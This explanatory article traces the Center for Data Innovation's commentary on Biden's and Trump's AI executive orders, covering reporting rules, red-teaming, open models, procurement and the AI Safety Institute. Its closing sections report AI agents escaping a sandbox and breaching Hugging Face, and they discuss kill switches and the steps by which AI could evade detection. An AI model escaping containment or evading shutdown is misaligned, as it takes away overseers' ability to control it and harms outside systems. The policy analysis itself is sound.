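# The Center for Data Innovation's responses to US executive action on AI, 2023 to 2026

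## The Center for Data Innovation and the executive actions it answered

The Center for Data Innovation (CDI) is a Washington think tank that works on public policy for data and artificial intelligence (AI). It is part of a larger think tank, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF). Since October 2023, CDI's analysts have commented on the AI directives of Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to report to the federal government. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office and set about promoting the industry. CDI welcomed both programs with reservations, although the two administrations disagreed about most of AI policy.

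### CDI, its speakers and its funding

ITIF, founded in 2006, is a nonprofit research institute with the tax status of a charity. It set up CDI in July 2013 to develop policies that would bring out the potential benefits of data, according to the founding announcement, *New Policy Research Center Focus Data Innovation* (2013). That aim has hardly changed. In *About the Center*, CDI, which has staff in Washington, London and Brussels, describes its business as "pragmatic public policies designed to maximize the benefits of data-driven innovation". CDI openly starts from the view that society gains when people make more use of data and AI, so readers can expect it to ask how much innovation any rule would prevent.

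Three people have spoken for CDI on the presidential orders, and their roles changed over the period. Daniel Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and served as its vice president and as director of CDI. He became president of ITIF on May 4, 2026, succeeding its founder, Robert Atkinson (ITIF, 2026). In late November 2026, the staff list in ITIF's *Center for Data Innovation* showed Castro as president of ITIF and nobody as director of CDI.

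Hodan Omaar wrote CDI's statements on Biden's order and on the AI Action Plan, the strategy the Trump administration published in July 2025. She was a senior policy analyst when she wrote the first, *Executive Order on AI Steers the United States in the Right Direction* (2023), and a senior policy manager by the second, *President Trump's AI Action Plan Meets the Moment*. Her ITIF staff profile, *Hodan Omaar*, lists her as a former senior policy manager whose latest publication dates from April 2026.

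Michelle Lopes Maldonado joined the Center for Data Innovation (CDI) as associate director of AI policy on June 1, 2026, one day before Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. She had just retired from the Virginia House of Delegates after three terms. According to ITIF (2026), she founded and chaired the legislature's technology caucus and worked on AI governance and data privacy. The federal government was then in open conflict with states over AI law, and her hiring gave CDI a spokesperson who had made technology policy in a state legislature.

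CDI describes its supporters only as corporations, charitable foundations and individuals. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists those who gave the foundation more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. Of the 61 entries, five are charitable foundations, one is "Anonymous", and the rest are companies and trade associations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Apple, Intel, Qualcomm and the chipmaker TSMC. Google also sponsored an event on international AI partnerships that CDI co-hosted in Washington in January 2026.

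A reader may infer from the list that companies with a direct financial stake in federal AI policy help fund an organization that evaluates it, but little more. ITIF gives no amounts in the list and no breakdown for CDI, so a reader cannot tell how much Microsoft gave or whether any of the money reached the people who wrote about AI. The list covers one recent year and does not show who the donors were when Omaar responded to Biden's order in 2023. OpenAI is not on the list, but that is weak evidence that it did not donate, given the threshold and the anonymous entry. The donors also have conflicting interests. Universal Music, Disney and the Motion Picture Association depend on copyright, while other companies on the list want wide freedom to train models on published work.

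ITIF professes "independence from external direction or bias", according to the World Economic Forum's profile of the organization, *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation*. ITIF set this principle for itself, so it cannot settle whether the organization is independent. A better test is whether CDI's arguments hold up regardless of who pays for them, and whether it ever takes a position that its donors would dislike.

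### What a president can do by order

Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* defines an executive order as a directive from the president to executive branch officials to take or stop some action. Each order is numbered, cites the authority the president relies on, and appears in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette. An order needs no vote in Congress because it does not create a statute. It governs how agencies use powers and money that Congress has already given them. Trump's AI orders close with standard language on these limits. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), for instance, requires agencies to act "consistent with applicable law and subject to the availability of appropriations" and gives no one a right to enforce it in court.

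Private companies are outside the executive branch, so a president needs statutory authority to bind them. In his AI order, *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023), Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industry and national defense, to require AI developers to report to the government. He used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act for a proposed rule on cloud-computing companies with foreign customers.

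For a similar reason, an executive order cannot override state law. Federal preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter, requires an act of Congress or a regulation based on one. The next president can also revoke an order on the first day in office.

### How CDI responds to an order

Think tanks have no formal role in executive action, and their influence depends on who reads them. Their quickest way to respond is a press statement. Omaar's statement on the 2023 order came out the day Biden signed it. It is three paragraphs long, while the order fills 36 pages of the Federal Register. Such statements record a first judgment of an order's direction, but they are poor evidence of what an organization thinks about particular provisions.

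News outlets quoted only parts of such statements, so CDI could seem to admire the order in one outlet and doubt it in another. ITIF's *Biden Executive Order Forces AI Companies to Share Safety Test Results* (2023) shows that *USA Today* used Omaar's opening line, that the order "sets a clear course for the United States". MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted a reservation from later in the statement. In that passage, reproduced in ITIF's *White House AI EO Draws Strong Initial Reviews* (2023), Omaar complained that policymakers forget that industry has not adopted certain solutions because they do not exist yet.

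The Trump White House was even more selective. Its *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025) collected praise from companies, trade groups and think tanks the day after the plan appeared. It included the warm first paragraph of Omaar's statement but omitted the second, in which she said public support for the plan would depend on visible gains such as lower energy bills and better healthcare.

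Formal comments are slower and more useful to officials. An agency or White House office publishes a request for views before it makes a decision, and anyone may respond in writing. CDI did so on March 14, 2025, when the White House was preparing the AI Action Plan, and again that December, when Omaar wrote to the International Trade Administration about a new program for AI exports. The effect of such comments is hard to establish. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025) reports that the White House received more than 10,000 comments on the plan. Afterwards, Anthropic and a wholesalers' association both announced that the plan contained recommendations they had made. Many of the comments presumably asked for the same things, so a match between the final text and any one group's recommendation, including CDI's, is weak evidence that one led to the other.

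### The 2023 order and the AI Safety Institute

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Its best-known part required companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model" to share safety test results. The term covers a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or more than 10²³ if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data.

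These companies had to report their training plans, how they protected their model weights (the numbers that determine a model's output), and the results of red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. The reporting provisions did not make a model's release conditional on the results.

Biden's order also gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes voluntary technical standards, 270 days to produce guidelines for red-teaming and to extend its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework to generative AI. Companies had to report the results of tests based on NIST's red-teaming guidelines. Until those guidelines existed, companies reported any red-teaming they had done on a short list of dangers that included biological weapons, software exploits and self-replication.

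Biden endorsed both testing AI models before release (pre-deployment evaluation) and measuring how they perform in use (post-deployment evaluation). Red-teaming is mostly done before release. CDI's reservation about the order was that Biden had called for standards in fields where researchers had no simple solutions.

The order also covered the government's own use of AI. It directed agencies to recruit specialists, train their staff and remove bureaucratic obstacles to safe use. The Defense and Homeland Security departments were each to run a pilot project using AI to help find and fix weaknesses in government software.

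The same order's sections on standards and testing assign the work to the Secretary of Commerce and the director of NIST. They don't mention the AI Safety Institute, the NIST body that tests AI models and develops safety standards, though people often credit the order with creating it. Senator Maria Cantwell did so on the day of signing, in a press release copied in Vote Smart's *Cantwell Applauds President Biden's Executive Order on AI* (2023), where she said the order "creates a new safety institute at the Commerce Department". The institute is easy to confuse with the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board, an advisory committee at Homeland Security that the order provides for just after those sections.

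The Department of Commerce (2023) announced the institute separately from the order, later the same week, to coincide with an AI safety summit in Britain. NIST explains in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership* that it set up the institute at Biden's direction to support the duties the order had given Commerce. Because the institute was separate from the order, the end of the order did not by itself end the institute. The Trump administration kept it and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025.

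### Revocation and the Trump orders

Trump revoked the 2023 order on January 20, 2025, through the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), which repealed 78 of the previous administration's orders and memoranda on subjects from climate to border policy. The AI order is item (ggg). Many accounts instead attribute the repeal to Executive Order 14179, which Trump signed three days later and which dealt only with AI. The mistake is understandable because the later order's opening section states that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies and directives", but further down it refers to the 2023 order as "the revoked Executive Order 14110".

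Guidelines and memoranda that agencies had issued under Biden's order stayed in effect after its repeal until someone withdrew them too. In the later order, Trump therefore told his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify any actions that stood in the way of American "dominance" in AI. Agency heads were then to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, as far as the law allowed. He also gave the Office of Management and Budget 60 days to revise two Biden-era memoranda, and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

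The AI Action Plan came out on July 23, 2025. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) counts "nearly a hundred Federal actions" in it, and Brookings sums up its three pillars as innovation, infrastructure and global influence. The plan has no legal force of its own, and most of what it promises depends on later decisions by agencies. Trump also signed three executive orders that day, which did have legal force. HSToday's *Trump Signs Trio of AI-Focused Executive Orders* reports that one set up a program to promote exports of American AI, another dealt with ideological bias in the AI that government uses, and the third aimed to speed up the building of data centers. In a statement, Omaar praised the plan and said its success would depend on results that ordinary Americans could see.

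By December 2025, several states had passed AI laws. Trump could not preempt them by executive order, so that month he directed federal lawyers to challenge them in court and his advisers to draft a national law for Congress.

Trump's order of June 2, 2026 was closer in subject to Biden's. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to strengthen the cyber defenses of government systems and to set up a clearinghouse, under the Treasury, to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. It also calls for a classified process to measure how capable AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers may then give the government access to them for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

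In 2023, Biden required companies to submit reports. Trump instead invited them to voluntarily provide access to the model itself, which could reveal much more. Trump added that nothing in the section authorized a mandatory license or preclearance for new models. NIST, which was central to Biden's order, has only a consulting role in this part of Trump's.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents and communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). His science adviser received 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Developers generally use the term for something narrower, a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. In December, some agencies were still writing "AI" (Giella,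 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). CDI still uses "AI" too, and in November it published a commentary on the choices that Congress faces "on AI". The statutory term has not changed either. Biden's 2023 order and Trump's January 2025 order both took their definition of "artificial intelligence" from the same section of the US Code, which only Congress can amend.

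## Whether oversight can be carried out: the response to Biden's 2023 order

### From voluntary commitments to a presidential order

CDI approved of the Biden administration's approach to AI before the 2023 order. In July 2023, seven American AI companies agreed with the White House on voluntary commitments to address AI risks. In a statement for CDI, Castro and Omaar welcomed this as "soft law", meaning commitments and guidelines that lack the force of a statute. They argued mainly that AI was developing quickly and that officials could write and refine such commitments much faster than new laws. They also argued that working with the companies' experts would let the government oversee the most advanced models without holding back innovation. They wanted the administration to urge its allies to take the same approach, especially the European Union, whose proposed AI Act they considered heavy-handed.

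A voluntary commitment that is easy to revise is also easy for a company to drop once it becomes expensive. Castro and Omaar did not discuss what the government should do if that happens.

The order Biden signed on October 30 went beyond soft law by requiring developers of the most powerful models to report to the government. Omaar still welcomed it for giving industry "long-awaited guidance for AI oversight". She listed its advice to companies: follow NIST's risk framework, watermark AI-generated content (mark it with a signal that software can later detect), consider the data they use in training, and include red-teaming in their tests. She also thought the order gave the United States more influence over other countries' AI rules. She did not mention the compulsory reports, so it is unclear how she reconciled them with CDI's preference for soft law.

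Her first reservations were about implementation. The order called for new standards for red-teaming, for detecting AI-generated content and for biological synthesis screening, in which suppliers of custom-made DNA check customers' orders for dangerous sequences. She complained that these solutions did not exist yet, so she wanted the government to keep funding research in these fields.

Omaar's other reservation was about AI adoption. She was encouraged that the order addressed it, since many proposals dealt only with what might go wrong, and she approved of the steps on education and healthcare. But she thought large-scale adoption would take much more investment and more detailed policies than the order envisaged. She added that government agencies should prepare for "a marathon—not a sprint".

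Castro's criticism was blunter and more sweeping than Omaar's. "There's a huge gap between goals and reality throughout the EO," he told POLITICO the same day, according to ITIF's *White House Offers a New Strategy for AI* (2023). ITIF quoted only that sentence, which does not specify which goals he meant. He may have meant the missing technical solutions, but he could equally have meant a lack of money or unrealistic deadlines.

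### Between EPIC and NetChoice

Other groups were less divided. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, called the order a landmark. EPIC (2023) valued it mainly for its measures on privacy and algorithmic discrimination, which Omaar did not mention. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, attacked the order, warning that a "knee-jerk reaction to wrap AI in red tape" could help competitors like China (Washington Times, 2023). It preferred better enforcement of existing laws.

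Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, feared that the administration would turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI". Omaar had praised much the same guidelines for their clarity. Thierer had some grounds for concern, because the reports that the order required drew on NIST's voluntary red-teaming guidelines. However, the reporting rules did not give the government power to block a model.

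Others also took a middle position on the order, as CDI did. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on NIST's Assignments*, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported a role for NIST in international standards but complained that the agency had refused it more time to comment, which it said could lead to inferior rules. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, liked the order's emphasis on testing because "you can't manage what you can't measure".

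These reactions also bear on CDI's independence. ITIF's recent donors include members of NetChoice, yet CDI did not adopt NetChoice's position. But the donors also include Anthropic, so CDI's welcome for the order probably would not have displeased all of them.

### The feasibility argument

Clark's point assumes that someone knows how to do the measuring, which is what Omaar doubted. Her objection amounts to this argument:

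1. The order calls for standards in red-teaming, biological synthesis screening and the detection of AI-generated content.
2. Researchers do not yet have simple solutions in these fields.
3. Companies have failed to adopt certain solutions because the solutions do not exist, rather than because companies are unwilling.
4. A demand for a solution does not create one, so the government must also pay for research.

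Omaar wanted research funding alongside the standards and did not ask Biden to withdraw them. Her argument would count against the standards only if companies had to comply before anyone knew how, and Biden's order did not require that for AI-generated content. According to NIST's *Executive Order Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, the Commerce Department first had to report on existing methods for authenticating, labeling and detecting such content, and on the potential for developing better ones.

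Watermarking shows how far her premises held at the time. In comments on NIST's April 2024 draft on the subject, the Center for Democracy and Technology (2024), a digital-rights group, highlighted NIST's finding that watermarking's success depended on the type of content. Watermarks worked best on digital images, though people could still remove or alter them. They were far less effective for text, particularly academic writing and languages other than English. A program can hide a signal in an image by slightly changing thousands of pixels without any visible effect, but a paragraph has far fewer places to hide one, and paraphrasing can erase it.

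But usable tools did exist for images. In early 2024, the American Action Forum's *Federal AI Action the First Step Toward NIST Guidance on AI Development* pointed to "significant developments" in labeling and watermarking. It named Google's SynthID, a watermarking system, and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which develops a standard for recording a file's origin and edits. Omaar was therefore largely right about text but too pessimistic about images.

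The mixed record also weakens her explanation of why companies held back. When a tool exists but few companies use it, they may lack an incentive. A watermark mainly benefits people who later see the content, while the developer bears the cost and may lose users to a competitor that leaves its output unmarked. A common standard might solve that problem, but more research would not.

A duty to set standards can also prompt the missing research. As part of its response to the order, NIST (2024) launched a series of challenges to support new methods for distinguishing human-made content from AI-generated content. Data & Society, a research institute, accepted Omaar's starting point but reached a different conclusion. Its *Response to RFI Related to NIST's Assignments Under the AI Executive Order* (2024) agreed with a congressional committee that AI safety methods lacked scientific validity,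 and argued that NIST therefore had the important task of building consensus on sound ones.

This reply has limits, since a deadline can organize research without guaranteeing a discovery. An agency that must publish on schedule may also endorse an immature method, and companies that satisfy a weak standard have less reason to look for a better one. The Software & Information Industry Association suggested a way around these problems in its comments on the AI Safety Institute's draft guidance on the misuse of AI models. The institute would give technical guidance where it had some and label other practices "aspirational", which would let officials publish a goal without implying that anyone knew how to reach it.

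CDI itself acted as though standards and research belonged together. Its *Letter in Support of the "The Future of AI Innovation Act"* (2024), sent to four senators that April, backed a bill that would establish the AI Safety Institute in law, create facilities for evaluating AI models and set up challenges to spur technical advances.

### Open models and reporting thresholds

CDI also commented on the order as agencies carried it out. NIST lists a CDI submission dated February 2, 2024, among the comments on its assignments under the order. In the following months, CDI advised other parts of the Commerce Department on which models deserved special scrutiny.

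The first of these filings concerned open models, whose weights anyone can download. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) had asked about their risks and benefits. Castro (2024), in *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models With Widely Available Model Weights*, urged the government not to restrict open models and drew a parallel with encryption. In 1991, Phil Zimmermann published Pretty Good Privacy, a free encryption program stronger than US export rules allowed. The government investigated him and eventually dropped the case. In Castro's account, policymakers came to see that restrictions kept encryption from law-abiding users and American companies but not from criminals.

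Castro also wanted officials to look at how much risk an open model adds. He argued that a chatbot that explains how to build a bomb adds little risk if a search engine turns up similar instructions. In his view, any regulation should cover specific high-risk uses, such as self-driving cars, rather than the development of image-recognition systems with thousands of possible uses.

The encryption parallel holds in one respect, since nobody can recall weights or code after publication. But that is also a reason for caution, because if a model did give attackers a serious new capability, a government that had waited for evidence of harm could not withdraw it. Castro accepted that officials should concentrate on models that greatly improve performance at dangerous tasks, but thought that the best countermeasures would usually be applied closer to the crime itself. NTIA's July 2024 report, which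 also examined the risks of open models, agreed with him that they bring more people into AI research and added that they reduce a few large developers' control of the market.

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, proposed a rule to put the order's reporting requirements into effect. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*, companies would report every quarter on models above the order's general computing threshold and on very large computing clusters, including their plans for the next six months.

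CDI's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024) supported collecting this information because it would help the government understand the industry's capabilities and vulnerabilities. CDI objected to using computing power as the trigger, since a model trained with less computing power could be more dangerous than a larger one. It preferred performance thresholds that officials would update as AI changed. It also asked for adjustments for open-source projects, whose scattered contributors may not know who "owns" or "possesses" a model.

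CDI had a good case against the computing threshold, but its alternative, a performance threshold, is open to the objection that Omaar had made to Biden's order. It needs a reliable test of dangerous capability, and Castro had told NTIA in March that no standardized benchmark existed for deciding whether a model posed a significant risk. Before training a model, a company knows roughly how much computing it will use but can only estimate how well the model will perform, so a performance threshold would be hard to apply to the plans that the government wanted to see. Officials could instead use computing power to decide which models need testing, and use the test results to decide what else a company must do.

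CDI had already discussed the difficulty of judging risk in advance when it wrote to the AI Safety Institute. In its *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), CDI commended the institute's draft guidance but asked it to separate predictable risks, such as those in drug development, from risks that depend on context, such as those from chatbots. It also asked the institute to consider systems of several AI models, in which misuse can spread from one model to another, and to add a way to report incidents.

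### Standard terms for government contracts

CDI's most practical proposal concerned how the government buys AI. In March 2024, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies to follow minimum practices, including impact assessments and real-world testing, whenever they used AI that affected people's safety or rights. Agencies that did not comply had to stop using the AI, and to comply, agencies would need technical information from their suppliers. CDI's *Comments to OMB on Responsible AI Procurement* (2024) suggested that suppliers test a system's accuracy and reliability while agencies assess its effects in their own work. CDI also asked OMB to support a menu of voluntary standard contract terms from which agencies could choose.

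In June 2024, Omaar argued publicly for standard contract terms in *OMB Should Help Create Standard Contractual Terms*. One reason was that agencies and suppliers lacked common definitions of basic terms such as "processed data" and "trained model", which made it harder to reach agreement. She also wanted to avoid defaulting to European contract terms. The European Commission had worked with legal experts on model clauses to match the EU's AI Act, and one clause requires suppliers to ensure that their data is "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete". American law had no such requirement, and Omaar applied her feasibility argument to contracts, saying that error-free data was often impractical or unnecessary.

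Her third reason was access for new suppliers, especially small companies unfamiliar with federal contracting. She cited a 2021 government report finding that about 87 percent of federal contracts for robotic process automation (software that performs repetitive office tasks) went to companies in Virginia and New York. Omaar (2025) repeated all three reasons in the March 2025 submission but left out a fourth, that standard terms would help agencies meet federal requirements such as impact assessments. She probably omitted it because Trump had by then ordered OMB to revise its Biden-era memoranda.

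The argument for shared definitions is the most convincing, because it would hold whatever rules the United States or the European Union adopted. Omaar gave no example of an American agency copying a European clause, and CDI's own April filing had recommended building an American version on the European work, which grew out of clauses that the city of Amsterdam wrote in 2018. The 87 percent figure covers only one kind of automation, but Omaar wrote in 2025 that federal AI contracts in general went largely to companies in those two states. The figure does not show that complicated procedures caused the pattern.

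Like Omaar, EPIC saw federal purchasing as a way to influence the industry. Omaar wanted voluntary terms that would make contracts easier to win, while EPIC wanted strong procurement rules that would set new standards for private developers. The government bought more than $100 billion of information technology in 2023, according to the White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024).

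OMB issued that guidance in October 2024. The National Contract Management Association's *OMB Issues AI Acquisition Guidance* called it "a first step towards establishing a standard framework" for AI contract requirements. CDI can claim little credit, since Congress had told OMB to work on AI contracts in a 2022 law. Omaar evidently thought the work was unfinished, because she asked for standard terms again five months later.

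### Two verdicts on the same order

In October 2023, Omaar found the order's "focus" on AI adoption encouraging. In March 2025, she told the Trump administration that the same order had been "overwhelmingly focused on risk mitigation", with its oversight boards, governance guidelines and guardrails. She wrote that the government needed to do more than "play defense".

Her position changed less than these phrases suggest. In 2023 she had already said that the order did too little to encourage AI adoption, and in 2025 she still acknowledged that Biden had instructed agencies to use AI. But she no longer praised the order's guidance on oversight, and she presented its safeguards mainly as evidence of misplaced priorities.

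Her criticism of the order in 2025 is more likely to reflect her audience than impatience with the detailed procedures agencies had developed from it. She was advising an administration that had revoked the order and wanted ideas for replacing it, so she had good reason to stress its failings. CDI had not objected to OMB's minimum practices in April 2024, and had said that many of them would help agencies detect threats to privacy and civil rights. She had also once said the order made the United States "an emerging global leader in AI governance", which officials would not have guessed from the 2025 submission alone. She still did not ask Trump to abandon federal oversight, and in the same submission she urged him to keep the AI Safety Institute.

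## Who should set the standards: the response to the repeal and later orders

### Castro's forecast and the reactions to the repeal

Trump's repeal of Biden's order in January 2025 left the future of the AI Safety Institute uncertain. In February, Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* reported Castro's view that the administration would probably keep the institute but might rename it. He suspected that policy would shift toward "more concrete definitions of harm" and pay less attention than Biden had to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). He added that companies would probably keep checking their systems for bias, but the federal government might care less about it.

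Castro was predicting what the administration would do. He did not tell Roll Call that the repeal was a good idea, although the word "concrete" suggests he had some sympathy for the change.

He was right about the institute, which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee (2026). He was only half right about harm. The AI Action Plan, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), directed NIST to delete references to DEI, misinformation and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework. Those deletions would narrow the framework without making its remaining definitions more precise.

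Other think tanks took sides on the repeal. The R Street Institute wrote that Trump had "rightly hit the reset button" and complained that Biden had stretched the Defense Production Act to regulate AI. It wanted Congress to authorize the AI Safety Institute if lawmakers thought the country needed one. In the Center for American Progress's *CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*, Nelson called the repeal politically motivated and asked whether it had been too much to expect developers to be open about their safety tests.

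In 2024 CDI had backed a bill to establish the institute in law, as R Street now suggested. It had also supported collecting information from developers, which Nelson wanted to continue.

### Keep the institute but change its work

Omaar had written about Trump's return to office in a November 2024 article, *For Trump, Delivering for Voters Means Delivering on AI*. She cited it in the March 2025 submission to support the point that good AI policy improves public services as well as preventing harm. She also asked the administration to "preserve but refocus" the institute, the sixth of the submission's seven recommendations.

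She argued first that the institute's standards give lawmakers a basis for legislation, although the institute does not make laws itself. If the federal government does not provide that basis, she wrote, states will respond to AI risks with their own rules, and businesses will have to comply with conflicting requirements.

The institute had mostly set technical benchmarks and supported pre-deployment evaluation. Omaar thought this work had value but had not given regulators the tools to write good policies. She wanted the institute to focus on post-deployment evaluation, so that regulators could respond to how AI actually performed rather than to "speculative worst-case scenarios".

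That would require data, so she proposed two national databases. One would collect AI incidents, as the Food and Drug Administration does for medical devices and the National Transportation Safety Board does for aviation. The other would catalog weaknesses in AI models, like the National Vulnerability Database for conventional software. Someone who discovered a way around one model's safeguards could record it before an attacker used it on another.

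Omaar also wanted the institute to help develop open-source tools for testing and securing AI. She cited government precedents in cybersecurity, including SELinux, a computer security system developed by the National Security Agency and now used worldwide. She recommended working with other countries on the safety of open-source AI, since countries that compete over models can still cooperate on incident reports and safety benchmarks.

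Most of these proposals dated from Biden's presidency and were not tailored to Trump. Castro had proposed tracking incidents and vulnerabilities in April 2024, and Omaar had called for a shift to post-deployment safety that October.

Omaar cited California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, as an example of a misguided state law. She objected that the bill relied "entirely on pre-deployment assessments" and required developers to predict a model's harms before they began training it. "Entirely" is an exaggeration, because the bill would also have made developers report safety incidents within 72 hours of learning about them. But its main duties applied before release, and her complaint that nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model is fair.

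Omaar's explanation of why states legislate is less convincing. California's legislature passed SB 1047 after the institute was set up. Voluntary federal standards might improve a state's law, but residents cannot enforce them, so a legislature that wants enforceable rules still has a reason to pass its own. In 2025 California also passed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. With that reporting requirement, California had begun to do what Omaar wanted the federal government to do. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad.

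### What the Action Plan gave the institute

The Action Plan of July 2025 kept the institute and gave it a long list of tasks, but they differed from Omaar's.

| What Omaar recommended | What the Action Plan contained |
|---|---|
| Keep the institute | Kept it under its new name, with a leading role in evaluating national security risks |
| Shift to post-deployment evaluation | No general shift; secure real-world testbeds, and efforts to measure productivity gains in fields such as healthcare and energy |
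| A national AI incident database | No database; standards and playbooks for teams that respond to AI incidents |
| A national AI vulnerability database | No new database; sharing through existing cybersecurity channels and a new information-sharing center led by Homeland Security |
| Open-source testing tools | Guidelines and resources to help federal agencies run their own evaluations |

The largest difference is the purpose of the evaluations. Under AGORA's text, the institute was to work with developers to evaluate frontier models for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to examine Chinese models for censorship, Communist Party talking points and possible backdoors. Evaluators can do most of this without knowing how a hospital or bank uses a model. Omaar had wanted data on ordinary failures, which would be more useful to a state legislator worried about insurance decisions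 or hiring.

The plan and Omaar's proposal were closer on AI incidents. An agency that responds to AI failures needs records of them, so the plan's response standards could eventually lead to something like Omaar's database. But a playbook that tells one organization what to do after a failure doesn't help others learn from it, as a database would.

### Is risk best judged in use?

Omaar's case for post-deployment evaluation is strong where harm depends on context. Her submission described a 91-year-old man in Wisconsin whose insurer, UnitedHealthcare, used an AI model to decide how long to pay for his nursing care and allegedly stopped too soon. A laboratory test of the model's accuracy might not have revealed that danger, which depended on how the insurer used the predictions.

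Other dangers come from the model's own capabilities. If a model can find and exploit software flaws, an attacker can use it on the day of release, so data on actual harm would be available only after an attack.

Omaar's two precedents also support testing before release. The FDA collects reports of faulty medical devices, but it also reviews many riskier devices before companies may sell them. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes of aircraft that another agency has already certified. In both fields, investigators use records of failures to supplement and improve the checks made beforehand.

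Testing before release also has a serious weakness. Today's tests can reveal that a system is dangerous but cannot prove that it is safe, as an opinion article in Fortune (2026) pointed out. A model may pass because it is harmless or because the testers did not try the right attack. That is a good reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee, but a failed test still gives a developer useful information before anyone gets hurt.

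Events in July 2026 exposed a problem with both approaches. AI agents at OpenAI escaped from their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, over a few weeks OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Britain's AI Security Institute all disclosed serious failures to contain agents.

Post-deployment evaluation could not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because the agents were not operating as a released product. A test to inform the release decision would also have come too late, since the agents reached outside systems from inside the developer's own environment. Developers need secure containment and monitoring as soon as they start running capable agents. Still, the breach strengthens the case for Omaar's incident database. Four organizations had similar failures in one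 summer, and each could have learned from the others' reports.

### CDI's answers in September 2026

CDI published two articles on these dangers in September 2026, while politicians and some AI executives were calling for a slowdown. In *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress*, Castro responded to Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who had put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. Castro argued that there was "no empirical basis" for any such number. He wrote that extinction would require an AI system to become far more capable, acquire harmful aims, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection and overcome every remaining obstacle. Researchers had demonstrated some of these steps in controlled settings, he wrote, but there was little evidence that the full sequence would happen.

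He wanted governments and companies to test dangerous capabilities, improve containment and monitoring, strengthen cybersecurity, and study how to understand and align AI systems. He argued that slowing AI progress might also slow safety research, because more capable AI could help with much of this work.

Castro is right that nobody can calculate the odds of extinction from past cases, but the same lack of data makes it hard to call the risk small. He compared it with an old fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Physicists could answer that fear with evidence, because cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years without harm, but AI developers have no comparable record.

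Several of Castro's recommendations are hard to reconcile with CDI's earlier emphasis on post-deployment evaluation, since developers mostly test for dangerous capabilities before release. He had stressed other tools in December 2025. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) summarizes an article in which he preferred incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems to a ban. By September 2026, he was giving more weight to containment and testing.

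The article is also limited evidence of CDI's independence from its donors. In it, Castro disagreed with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who had supported slowing frontier development. Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet, are both on ITIF's donor list, so CDI was willing to contradict a donor's chief executive in public. This does not prove that CDI is independent, because other donors, such as the chipmaker NVIDIA, would presumably lose sales in a slowdown.

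Two days later, CDI's *AI Kill Switches Won't Solve the Rogue AI Problem*, by ITIF research assistant David Kertai, addressed the proposal to require companies to build "kill switches" that officials could use in an emergency. Kertai warned that hackers would try to seize a remote shutdown mechanism or send it false orders. He added that the developer of an open model may not know where copies are running or be able to stop them, and that operators may be able to contain an agent more precisely by revoking its credentials or cutting off its network access.

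Kertai used the Hugging Face breach as his main example. He conceded that a shutdown might have stopped the agents from going further, but said OpenAI would still have had to revoke stolen credentials and rebuild compromised systems. Officials also cannot switch off the right system until someone identifies it, and Kertai pointed out that OpenAI did not publicly connect the intrusion to its own agents until four days after they entered Hugging Face's systems on July 16.

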